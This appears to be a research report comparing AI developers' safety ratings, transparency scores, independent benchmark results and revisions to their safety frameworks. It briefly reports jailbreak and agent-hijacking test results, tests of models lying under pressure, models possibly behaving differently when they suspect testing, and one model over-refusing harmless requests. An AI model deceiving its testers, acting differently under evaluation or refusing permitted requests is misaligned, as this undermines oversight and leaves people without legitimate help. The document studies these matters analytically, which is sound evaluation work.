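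Wan and colleagues think companies that take part score higher mainly because they can use their submissions to publish facts for the first time, such as an organisation chart that the team couldn't otherwise have found. These companies may also be more open in general. On six questions about things that are public by nature, such as a change log or terms of use, they averaged 4.6 points against 3.5 for the others. This gap is much smaller than the overall one, so a large part of the overall difference probably reflects willingness to fill in the index's questionnaire.

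All 13 companies could respond to their first scores, and this stage raised the average by almost ten points. Anthropic engaged extensively with the team even though it wrote no submission. Of the seven companies in the winter comparison, only Google, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own submissions. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI might have scored higher by writing them too, without changing how they build or test models.

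### Why IBM can lead on transparency

IBM got all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI got at most three each. IBM was the only company to name its sources of licensed data, and only IBM and Writer said what their models cost to build. IBM put the figure at about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. Such information is useful to customers, competitors and regulators, but it gives almost no indication of whether a company has checked its models for dangerous capabilities.

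Business customers are one likely reason for this openness. Companies that build products on a model take on some of its risks, so they may ask for details about training data and safeguards that few ordinary users would read. The three highest-scoring developers all sell mainly to businesses. A developer that mostly serves consumers has less to gain from the same disclosures, however careful it is about safety. Developers facing copyright lawsuits also have a reason to say little about their training data.

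Counting only the ten questions in the index's groups on a model's risks and on measures to reduce them removes most of this material. A few other questions, such as those on bug bounties and incident reports, also concern safety, but the published company scores don't show all of them separately. IBM still comes first, with 9 points out of 10. Anthropic and OpenAI have 7 each, AI21 Labs 6, Amazon 5, Writer 4, Google 3 and DeepSeek 2. Meta and Mistral have 1 each, and Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI have none.

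With these scores, the correlation with the winter Safety Index rises from 0.71 to 0.80, but the correlation with the summer edition falls from 0.79 to 0.68. Since the changes go in opposite directions and depend on a few yes-or-no answers, they don't show that disclosure about risk predicts safety grades better than disclosure in general. Companies with equal scores are given the average of their ranks.

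IBM's lead on these ten questions doesn't show that it handles the most serious risks well, because each developer says for itself which risks it considered. For the question on risk evaluation, IBM listed seven benchmark scores, for harms such as explicit content, discrimination, violence and leaks of personal information. Those are reasonable things for a business supplier to measure, but they don't show whether IBM tests for help with biological weapons or for attempts to evade human control. Such tests may also matter less for IBM, since its cost estimate was for a small model that is probably far less capable than the ones the Safety Index covers.

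A company can also test a model and still not earn the point for risk evaluation, because only results published at release count. Google got one of the five points on risks, while Google DeepMind got a C+ for Risk Assessment in both editions of the Safety Index. The two schemes used different evidence from different times, so the scores don't contradict each other, but they show how much a "risk disclosure" rating depends on its exact criteria.

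### Document-based ratings that disagree

Because all the schemes rely heavily on documents, one might expect every pair to agree. They don't.

| Ratings compared | Companies in both | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency index and Safety Index (Winter 2025) | 7 | 0.71 |
| Transparency index and Safety Index (Summer 2026) | 8 | 0.79 |
| Transparency index and framework scores | 6 | 0.54 |
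| Transparency index and White House scores | 6 | −0.26 |
| Framework scores and White House scores | 8 | 0.86 |
| Framework scores and Safety Index (Winter 2025) | 5 | 0.70 |
| White House scores and Safety Index (Winter 2025) | 4 | 0.80 |

The negative correlation is surprising because Wang and colleagues modelled their method on an earlier edition of the transparency index, and two people worked on both studies. The main cause is IBM, which ranked first of the six companies on transparency and last on the White House commitments. Without IBM, the correlation is 0.31, but that figure is based on only five companies.

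The two studies cover different topics. A third of the transparency questions concern data, computing power and other inputs that the largest developers keep private. The White House indicators include companies' attacks on their own models, rewards for reporting flaws, and safety research, and the largest developers publish much more about these topics. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places for the White House commitments. The transparency index covers five of them, which scored between 31 and 46, far below IBM. How open a company appears therefore depends a great deal on the topics a rater picks.

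The highest correlation in the table, 0.86, is between the framework scores and the White House scores. Companies that write stronger frameworks might keep their promises better, but a detailed framework could also improve both scores, because Wang and colleagues looked for evidence in published documents, including safety frameworks. The framework scores also overlap with the Safety Index. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence for the index's Safety Frameworks domain, although the institute's own reviewers decide the grades.

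SaferAI acknowledges in its report that its scores may not reflect what companies actually do. Its ranking puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI attributes this difference partly to Meta's framework, which contains more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. It also notes that other ratings give credit for things outside the framework, such as safety research and model cards.

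### What a zero for security means

Scores for the White House commitment on protecting model weights illustrate how hard it is to interpret missing evidence. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of cybersecurity measures for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The average score was 17%, the lowest for any commitment. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of three points each.

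A zero means that the search found no adequate public evidence, not that the company's security is poor. Only one of the eight commitments concerned public reporting, so a company did not break its commitments simply by not publishing information about its security. Some companies on the list develop few models of their own, which makes the commitment less relevant to them.

The transparency index later included a similar question, and companies did much better on it. Eight of the 13 disclosed measures against the theft or unauthorised release of their weights. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference from the White House study to new disclosures that their index prompted. IBM received the point, after scoring zero for weight security in the earlier study. It may have improved its security in between, or it may only have described what it already did. The scores don't show which, so a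 researcher who treated them as measures of practice would record an improvement that may not have happened.

The change shows that at least some companies could have disclosed more without much difficulty. Wan and colleagues think a developer can meet their standard with little or no loss of security. If so, fear of helping thieves is a weak excuse for disclosing nothing, though still a good reason to leave out details.

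### Information Sharing and Risk Assessment in the same index

The Safety Index grades Information Sharing and Risk Assessment separately, and these categories seem to correspond to documentation and practice. In the Summer 2026 edition, the grades in the two categories are very similar.

| Company | Information Sharing | Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ |
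| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F |
| xAI | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| Mistral | D- | F |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the winter edition. The institute publishes only letter grades for each domain, so many companies tie, and the underlying averages might give somewhat different correlations.

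This is weak evidence that open companies test more carefully, because common-method bias could produce much of the correlation. The institute says the Risk Assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out, not promises, but reviewers can only grade the tests they know about. According to the text accompanying the grades, companies at the bottom offer "little to no substance to assess". An F for such a company could mean that it did no serious testing or that it published nothing about its testing.

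The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, "making it difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". It also has to assume that official reports are truthful, because it can't verify individual claims.

Disclosure also affects the Risk Assessment grade more directly. One of the domain's six indicators covers elicitation, the methods a tester uses to bring out a model's full abilities, and reviewers judge how openly a company describes them. A company that used excellent methods but kept them private would do badly on that indicator. Answering the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators, and six of the survey's questions are about letting outsiders test a model before release, which is a Risk Assessment indicator. Completing the survey can therefore help a company's grades in both domains,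 though Z.ai completed it and still got an F for Risk Assessment.

Differences between countries could have a similar effect. All three Chinese companies failed Risk Assessment. The institute gave its reviewers background on Chinese regulation and warned that voluntary safety commitments may be scarce in China partly because regulators there have different expectations. The grades don't show whether Chinese developers do less testing for catastrophic risks or have less reason to publish it in a form that this panel would see.

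Information Sharing, too, covers more than documentation. It includes whether companies publish the instructions that guide their models, but also whether they have signed the EU code, how they lobby on safety laws and whether their leaders talk publicly about extreme risks. A reviewer who generally approves of a company might grade it generously in several domains. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check for this.

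Information Sharing has a correlation of 0.98 with Safety Frameworks, 0.93 with Governance and Accountability, and 0.84 with Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling future systems. If openness were linked to careful testing in particular, one would expect the correlation with Risk Assessment to stand out from these, and it does not. The pattern looks more like a general difference between three well-documented companies and the rest, although it would also appear if those three were better at everything.

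Documents are probably better evidence for some practices than for others. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws, and it can't attract many of them unless the company announces it, so the absence of an announcement is good evidence that no public programme exists. When a company says that an independent group tested its model before release, that group can confirm or deny it. But outsiders have no comparable way to check how hard a company's own staff tried to make a model misbehave. Security spending to protect model weights is even harder to judge, and the institute left it out of the index because companies rarely disclose it.

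## Independent tests of models set against the documentation

Independent tests of released models avoid most of the common-method bias that affects ratings drawn from documents. If developers with fuller documentation also build stronger safeguards, their models should do better on these tests.

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Safety Index provides data for this comparison. Its Current Harms domain includes results from four outside benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and its reviewers also graded the same companies on Information Sharing.

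### What the four benchmarks measure

HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests. HarmBench measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test for social prejudice. SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam consist of dangerous or hostile prompts, and XSTest checks whether a model can avoid harm without becoming unhelpful. Two language models score the answers in every test except BBQ, where an answer must match the correct one exactly.

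AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories taken from government regulations and company policies. A model's score is the share of requests it appropriately refuses. TrustLLM is broader and covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics.

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety averages each model's scores on six tests, and a lower average is better. The tests cover attacks on models that act as agents, hazardous virology questions, misplaced confidence, lying under pressure, and deception and harm in text-based games. The traits they measure don't automatically improve as models become more capable, so it's harder for a company to pass off a more capable model as a safer one.

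The institute collected these scores in May 2026.

| Company and model | Information Sharing | Current Harms | HELM Safety (max. 1) | AIR-Bench (max. 1) | TrustLLM (max. 1) | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | B+ | B- | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | B- | C | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | B- | C | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
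| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | D- | – | – | – | – |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | D | C- | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3.6 Max | D | C- | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | D | F | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | D- | D- | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral, Large 3 | D- | F | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Two of Google's scores may be unreliable. Its HELM Safety average leaves out a score of zero on BBQ, and including it would lower the average to 0.70. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would score far above zero, so the model probably answered in a format the scoring system didn't accept. Google's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 is lower than all four category scores listed beneath it, which range from 0.81 to 0.85. An average can't be lower than every score it includes, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

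### Disclosure and the Current Harms grades

The letter grades suggest a strong link. Several companies have the same grade, so the short formula for rank correlation is not exact. The full method starts by finding how far each company is from the average rank, which is 5 for nine companies, in each of the two rankings. It then multiplies each company's two distances and adds up the products.

| Company | Information Sharing rank | Current Harms rank | Product of distances from 5 |
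|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Meta | 4 | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| Z.ai | 6 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| xAI | 6 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek | 8.5 | 6.5 | 5.25 |
| Mistral | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.25 |

The products add up to 47. The squared distances add up to 57 for Information Sharing and 58 for Current Harms, so the correlation is 47 / √(57 × 58), or 0.82.

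As with the transparency index, much of the agreement comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind leading on both measures. Among the other six companies, the rank correlation is 5 / √(15 × 16), or 0.32. Two unrelated rankings of six companies would often agree that well.

The Current Harms grade also includes evidence other than test results. The other five indicators in the domain cover watermarks on AI-generated content, user privacy, protection against customers removing safeguards, safety incidents and military work. Meta has no benchmark scores, so its D- must come from other evidence. Some of the non-test evidence consists of companies' own policies and announcements, which brings back part of the bias that testing was supposed to avoid.

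### The same comparison with test scores

The link is weaker when the benchmark scores are used directly. The next table repeats the calculation for the eight companies that have scores. The last column replaces the Information Sharing grades with the December 2025 transparency index, which covers all of them except Z.ai.

| Measure of tested behaviour | Calculation for Information Sharing | Correlation with Information Sharing | Correlation with transparency index |
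|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 27.25 / √(39 × 41.5) | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| AIR-Bench | 15.25 / √(39 × 41) | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| TrustLLM | 25.25 / √(39 × 39.5) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Center for AI Safety | 31.5 / √(39 × 42) | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Current Harms grade, for comparison | 35.25 / √(39 × 40.5) | 0.89 | 0.95 |

All eight correlations with benchmarks are positive, so companies that disclose more tend to have models that score better. But the evidence is weak. With eight companies and no ties, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.64 about one time in twenty, and one of at least 0.38 nearly one time in five. The four benchmarks also overlap in what they measure and test mostly the same models, so their results are not independent.

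The correlations also depend on how Google's doubtful scores are treated. Counting its zero on BBQ would lower the correlation between HELM Safety and Information Sharing from 0.68 to 0.46. Moving its AIR-Bench average into the range of its category scores would raise the correlation between AIR-Bench and Information Sharing from 0.38 to 0.53.

In both columns, the Current Harms grade matches disclosure more closely than any benchmark does. This may be justified, since reviewers also considered real incidents, or their general opinion of a company may have influenced the grade. Either way, anyone relying on the letter grades would overestimate how well disclosure predicts a model's behaviour in tests.

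Outside the top three, the correlation between disclosure and benchmark scores depends on how disclosure is measured. Among the five lower-ranked companies with scores, the correlations between Information Sharing and the benchmarks range from 0.58 to 0.87. However, these companies have only two Information Sharing grades, D and D-, and the result depends heavily on Mistral, which has a D- and came last on every benchmark. With the transparency index, which covers four of the five, the correlations range from −0.4 to 0.6.

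### Companies that test better or worse than their disclosure suggests

Alibaba and Z.ai both got a D for Information Sharing, but Alibaba scored highest on HELM Safety and Z.ai scored highest on AIR-Bench. One reason may be Chinese rules on AI-generated content, which apply no matter how little a company publishes about safety.

These good results don't extend to every kind of harm. On the hazardous virology questions, Alibaba's model scored 99.5 and Z.ai's 98.4. The institute says this test measures refusals, but low numbers count as good in the average, so the scores must be the percentage of questions the models did not refuse. Alibaba also has no score for attacks on agents, so its average on the Center for AI Safety tests leaves them out. The other four low-disclosure companies did badly on that test. Z.ai's model scored only 0.46 on XSTest, the lowest of the eight, so its high score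 on AIR-Bench may partly reflect a tendency to refuse harmless requests as well.

Z.ai also publishes its best model's weights, so users can run the model themselves and remove its tendency to refuse. A refusal score therefore measures how the model behaves as supplied, but not how well it would resist a determined attacker.

xAI discloses about as much as Alibaba and Z.ai but failed Current Harms. Its benchmark scores don't explain the F, since they match Google's published averages on three benchmarks and are better on the fourth. Reviewers instead pointed to the mass production of sexualised images with Grok, including images of children. The four benchmarks mainly test text, so they would not have detected this problem.

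Google's test results also don't match its disclosure. Its Information Sharing grade equals OpenAI's, but its model did worse than OpenAI's on all four benchmarks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood its attacks on their safeguards, while xAI's and Google's did not.

Ordinary benchmarks can also make safeguards look stronger than they are. Several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the AILuminate benchmark under normal use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to jailbreak it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its testers needed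 to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

### Developers' results checked by outsiders

Outsiders can also check a document's accuracy by repeating the measurements the developer reports, but they don't often do so. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

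How often reported scores disagreed depended on how the researchers grouped the results. Scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 groups (52%) in which several organisations had reported the same measure, but in only 7.2% of all pairings with more than one reporting party.

Scores vary with the prompts and settings a tester uses, so differences of this size don't show that anyone was dishonest. But outsiders can't work out the cause if developers don't publish their settings. For 180 pairings with both a developer's and an outsider's result, Reuel and colleagues found none of the basic settings in the developers' entries and 17% of them in the outsiders'. Their database may have missed settings that developers described elsewhere.

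Testing by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) shows how a document can contain accurate numbers and still mislead. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek's published results suggested that the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI chose its own benchmarks in advance, some of them private, and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

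| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| PortBench (private software tasks) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private reasoning puzzles) | 46% | 63% |

The disagreement was over which tests best represent the model. A reader who checked only whether DeepSeek's published figures were accurate could have missed it.

Similarly, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reproduced Z.ai's results on two benchmarks but did not confirm the company's claim that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on its private software tasks.

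Z.ai reported no results at all on three subjects that matter more for safety. CAISI tested all three.

| Subject | What Z.ai reported | What CAISI found |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capabilities | Nothing | Probably the strongest of any open-weight model at release, and similar to Opus 4.6 |
| Resistance to hijacking when acting as an agent | Nothing | No successful hijacking with publicly available attacks, and probably more robust than other open-weight models |
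| Safeguards against misuse | Nothing | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and answered more sensitive biology questions than US models did |

Z.ai's documentation therefore omitted areas where its model tested well as well as areas where it tested badly. A rater who treated every missing result as a failure would have been wrong about hijacking but roughly right about biology.

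CAISI ran the downloaded model on its own servers and warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially for safeguards. It tested the American models with the extra filters in their public versions. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between a downloaded model and an American service, but it may understate the protection Z.ai gives its own customers.

These checks mostly concern general ability, because developers seldom publish safety results that an outsider could repeat. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but few do so on responsible AI benchmarks. A company has a commercial reason to exaggerate its model's coding skill, and it has a reason to understate dangerous skills if they would trigger expensive safeguards. Accurate reporting on coding therefore isn't good evidence that a company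 also reports accurately on whether its model could help someone make biological weapons.

### What outside tests miss

Independent scores can also mislead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent tester, recorded 93.18% on GPQA-Diamond when it sent the questions that Claude Fable 5 refused to a different Anthropic model, and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. Someone comparing either score with Anthropic's would need to know how both Vals AI and Anthropic had treated refusals.

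Testers may also be unable to examine the safeguards that users have. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the UK institute tested the model, but a configuration problem stopped the institute from verifying how well the final version worked.

The benchmarks cover a narrow part of safety. AIR-Bench rewards refusal, so a developer can raise its score by making a model more cautious, even if this makes the model less useful to people with legitimate questions. HELM Safety and AIR-Bench mostly use single requests, so they can miss harm that builds up over weeks of conversation, such as a chatbot reinforcing a user's delusions or encouraging self-harm. The Future of Life Institute says it probably understates the extent of harm because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents. Models may also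 behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Benchmark scores also can't measure governance, such as whether a company followed its safety framework when it decided to release a model.

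## How documentation changed once it was scored and regulated

Unlike ratings and tests from a single year, comparisons over time can show whether developers have begun writing for the people who score them. Stanford's transparency index has had three editions since 2023, and seven of the twelve developers with safety frameworks have revised them. If disclosure has become a target, as Goodhart's law would suggest, documents should have improved on whatever raters and regulators check, while the underlying safety work changed little.

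### New disclosures in the 2024 transparency index

For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, the index team searched for public information about ten companies, which scored 37 out of 100 on average. By May 2024 the average was 58. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same 100 questions but asked developers to submit their own answers, which could include facts they had never published. Fourteen did.

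Developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. Some of these answers fell short of the standard for a point, so the new information added 14.2 points to the average score, roughly two thirds of the 21-point rise. Without it, the average would have been about 44. The rest of the rise probably has several causes, including public documents that the first search missed and a different set of companies. Cohere and Inflection, which were in the first edition, declined to take part in the second.

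This process gave the public new information, but little of it concerned safety. Most of it was about computing power, usage policies and the workers who produce training data. Writer, for example, revealed that it had trained its models on 1,024 chips for 74 days, and several companies earned points for stating that they used no outside workers to produce data. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated text because the tool wasn't accurate enough. Bommasani and colleagues describe no disclosure of a new safety test or safeguard.

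Three developers chose the same model for both editions, so a new model can't explain the changes in their scores. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for Jurassic-2, Meta gained 6 for Llama 2, and OpenAI gained 1 for GPT-4. AI21 may have done some extra testing between editions, but most of its 50-point gain must have come from documenting more. The company published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the scoring process.

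Scores on the questions about risk rose by 1.6 points per company, though a company could earn the same point by publishing the results of an old test as by running a new one. Developers did best on the easiest questions. Twelve of the fourteen described their models' risks, but only five had evaluated unintentional harms, such as bias, and only four had evaluated deliberate misuse. Companies may have been collecting easy points, but we would expect the same pattern if testing is simply harder than writing.

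### Why the 2024 and 2025 averages are not comparable

The average fell to 41 in the 2025 edition, but Wan and colleagues had rewritten most of the index, so the drop does not by itself show that companies became less transparent. They kept nine of the old questions unchanged, adapted others to produce 36, and added 55 new ones. Many questions became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point with a vague description of what its model can do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A few became easier, such as those that ask only about a company's five largest sources of data.

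The set of companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new and averaged 21.5 points. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell about 6 points, from 55.3 to 49.2, while the average for the whole index fell 17. The change in companies therefore accounts for about 11 of the 17 points. The remaining 6 could come from stricter questions, less disclosure, or the fact that two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, no longer wrote their own submissions.

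Some companies withdrew information. OpenAI stopped naming its supplier of computing power. Its GPT-4 system card described how reviewers and automated classifiers caught misuse and what happened to offending users, but the card for its later model o3 includes far less about enforcement. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with regular reports on the malicious uses it has disrupted, so the missing detail probably isn't evidence that OpenAI enforces its rules less.

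The best evidence that companies tailor their answers to the index comes from IBM, which scored 95. Wan and colleagues supplied sample answers for the first time in 2025, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the samples. Following them was sensible, and IBM still had to provide the facts.

Most other companies made little effort to score well. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the index team approached submitted reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did, and one that declined said its team was too busy. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. Goodhart's law may help explain the scores of a few companies that sell mainly to businesses, but it can't explain why seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025.

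### How Zhu measured unannounced changes

Safety frameworks are a better place to look for the effects of regulation, because both SB 53 and the EU code impose duties on companies that revise their frameworks. In a September 2026 study, Zhu examined how much a reader would learn about a revision from the company's own account of it, such as a change log or blog post.

The study traces 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. A commitment is any statement that the company will, intends to or may do something. A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. New commitments also count as material changes.

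Zhu then puts each material change into one of three groups.

- The company announced it. Meta's change log, for example, states that the company replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models.
- The company partially announced it. Microsoft cut its reviews of its framework from every six months to at least every twelve, but its log mentions only "adjusting" the schedule.
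- The company was silent. OpenAI added a footnote saying that models derived from one below its "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, and its log doesn't mention this.

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes. Those eight contain 392 material changes, of which 134 were partially announced and 118 were not announced at all. The strict rate of silent revision, which counts partially announced changes as silent, is therefore 64% (252 of 392). The lenient rate, which counts only the unannounced changes as silent, is 30% (118 of 392).

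| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
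| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Longer accounts were not much more informative. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words and a strict rate of 67%, while Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had 358 words and the lowest strict rate, 48%. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to leave less out, but eight revisions are too few to be sure.

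Companies also replaced some files without changing the version number. By late March 2025, Meta had quietly edited its framework so it no longer covered models that only match the most capable existing ones.

### Frameworks that grow while their promises weaken

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If we include them and count each as a strengthening, the share falls to 48%. But Zhu counts all changes equally, and a new commitment to hold a yearly review doesn't make up for the loss of a commitment to stop training.

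A framework can therefore become more complete and weaker at the same time. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments and strengthened slightly more of its existing ones than it weakened, but it dropped an unconditional promise not to release high-risk models. A reader who checked only which topics it covered would see an improvement. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found a similar pattern at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies had published more complete frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

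The gap that Zhu used to test for decoupling (70% for weakening changes and 52% for strengthening ones) appears only on the strict measure. The lenient rates are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So companies were about equally likely to omit the two kinds of change entirely, but they described the weakening ones more vaguely. For example, when Google DeepMind dropped the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, it said only that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

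These figures depend on a lot of judgement. Zhu, the study's only author, designed the coding rules and made the final decisions. Claude models helped with the coding, and their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Two other Claude models agreed closely with the final codes on which commitments had changed and how. They agreed much less on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent, and their agreement there was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

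Rechecking the disputed cases cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only fell from 67% to 64%. Zhu's main measure counts each change separately, so a company that announces one of five changes in a section of its framework has four failures. Counting by section instead, and treating a section as announced if any change in it was, lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Zhu has no figures for other regulated industries, so it's hard to say whether AI companies are unusually bad at announcing changes.

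The laws haven't obviously helped. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days, and the EU code requires a change log explaining how and why the framework changed. Neither requires a list of every changed commitment. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. There are too few revisions to infer much about the law's effect from this difference, but there is no sign of the improvement its supporters would have hoped for.

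### Weaker promises to pause

The most important changes concern what companies say they will do if a model becomes too dangerous for their safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Zhu's study quotes some of the clauses involved.

| Company and date | Earlier position | Later position |
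|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause training or delay release whenever safety measures fall behind | Act promptly to reduce the risk, if necessary with quicker interim measures that give the same assurance |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No exception for rivals' behaviour | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No comparison with rivals | May consider how much risk a model adds to that from competitors' models |
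| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause training of a model that needs stronger security until the security is in place | Delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while Anthropic has a significant lead |
| Meta, April 2026 | Do not release high-risk models | Release them if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |

Only Anthropic's clauses are about pausing training. The other companies' clauses are about safeguards and release, and those promises are easier to keep, so "pause pledge" is a loose term for what these companies changed.

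Anthropic also gave the fullest explanation. In its announcement of version 3.0, it said that it wanted "realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and that the whole industry would have to deal with some risks together. OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to competition in the clauses themselves. Meta's log entry records its change but no reason for it.

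Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the institute's reviewers, said companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That goes further than these clauses do, because Meta's new text still requires safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate, and Anthropic's 2026 text still requires a delay in some circumstances. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several of the reviewers were already very worried about advanced AI. But the direction of the changes is clear from comparing the old and new texts.

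A company can become more open about a commitment while weakening it, as Anthropic did. In 2024 it replaced its original promise to pause without mentioning this in its change log. In 2026 it gave up much more and publicly argued for the decision. It has also published marked-up copies of several revisions, showing every edit, and Zhu found no other developer that does this. The copy for version 3.1 shows five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. Anthropic would score higher on candour for that document but lower on the strength of its policy.

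Anthropic's candour was also incomplete. It published no marked-up copy of version 3.0, its largest revision, though it did for smaller revisions before and after. It also published a long account of that version without mentioning that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

### Gaming, honest revision or legal caution

If companies were gaming their ratings, they should have added whatever raters count and neglected the rest. The growth of frameworks fits this, as do the vaguer descriptions of changes that weakened them. The shift from "will" to "may" fits poorly, because SaferAI rewards firm promises. But the weaker wording may not have lowered ratings much. Anthropic's overall Safety Index score barely changed after it rewrote its pause commitment, although other changes may have offset the rewrite's effect.

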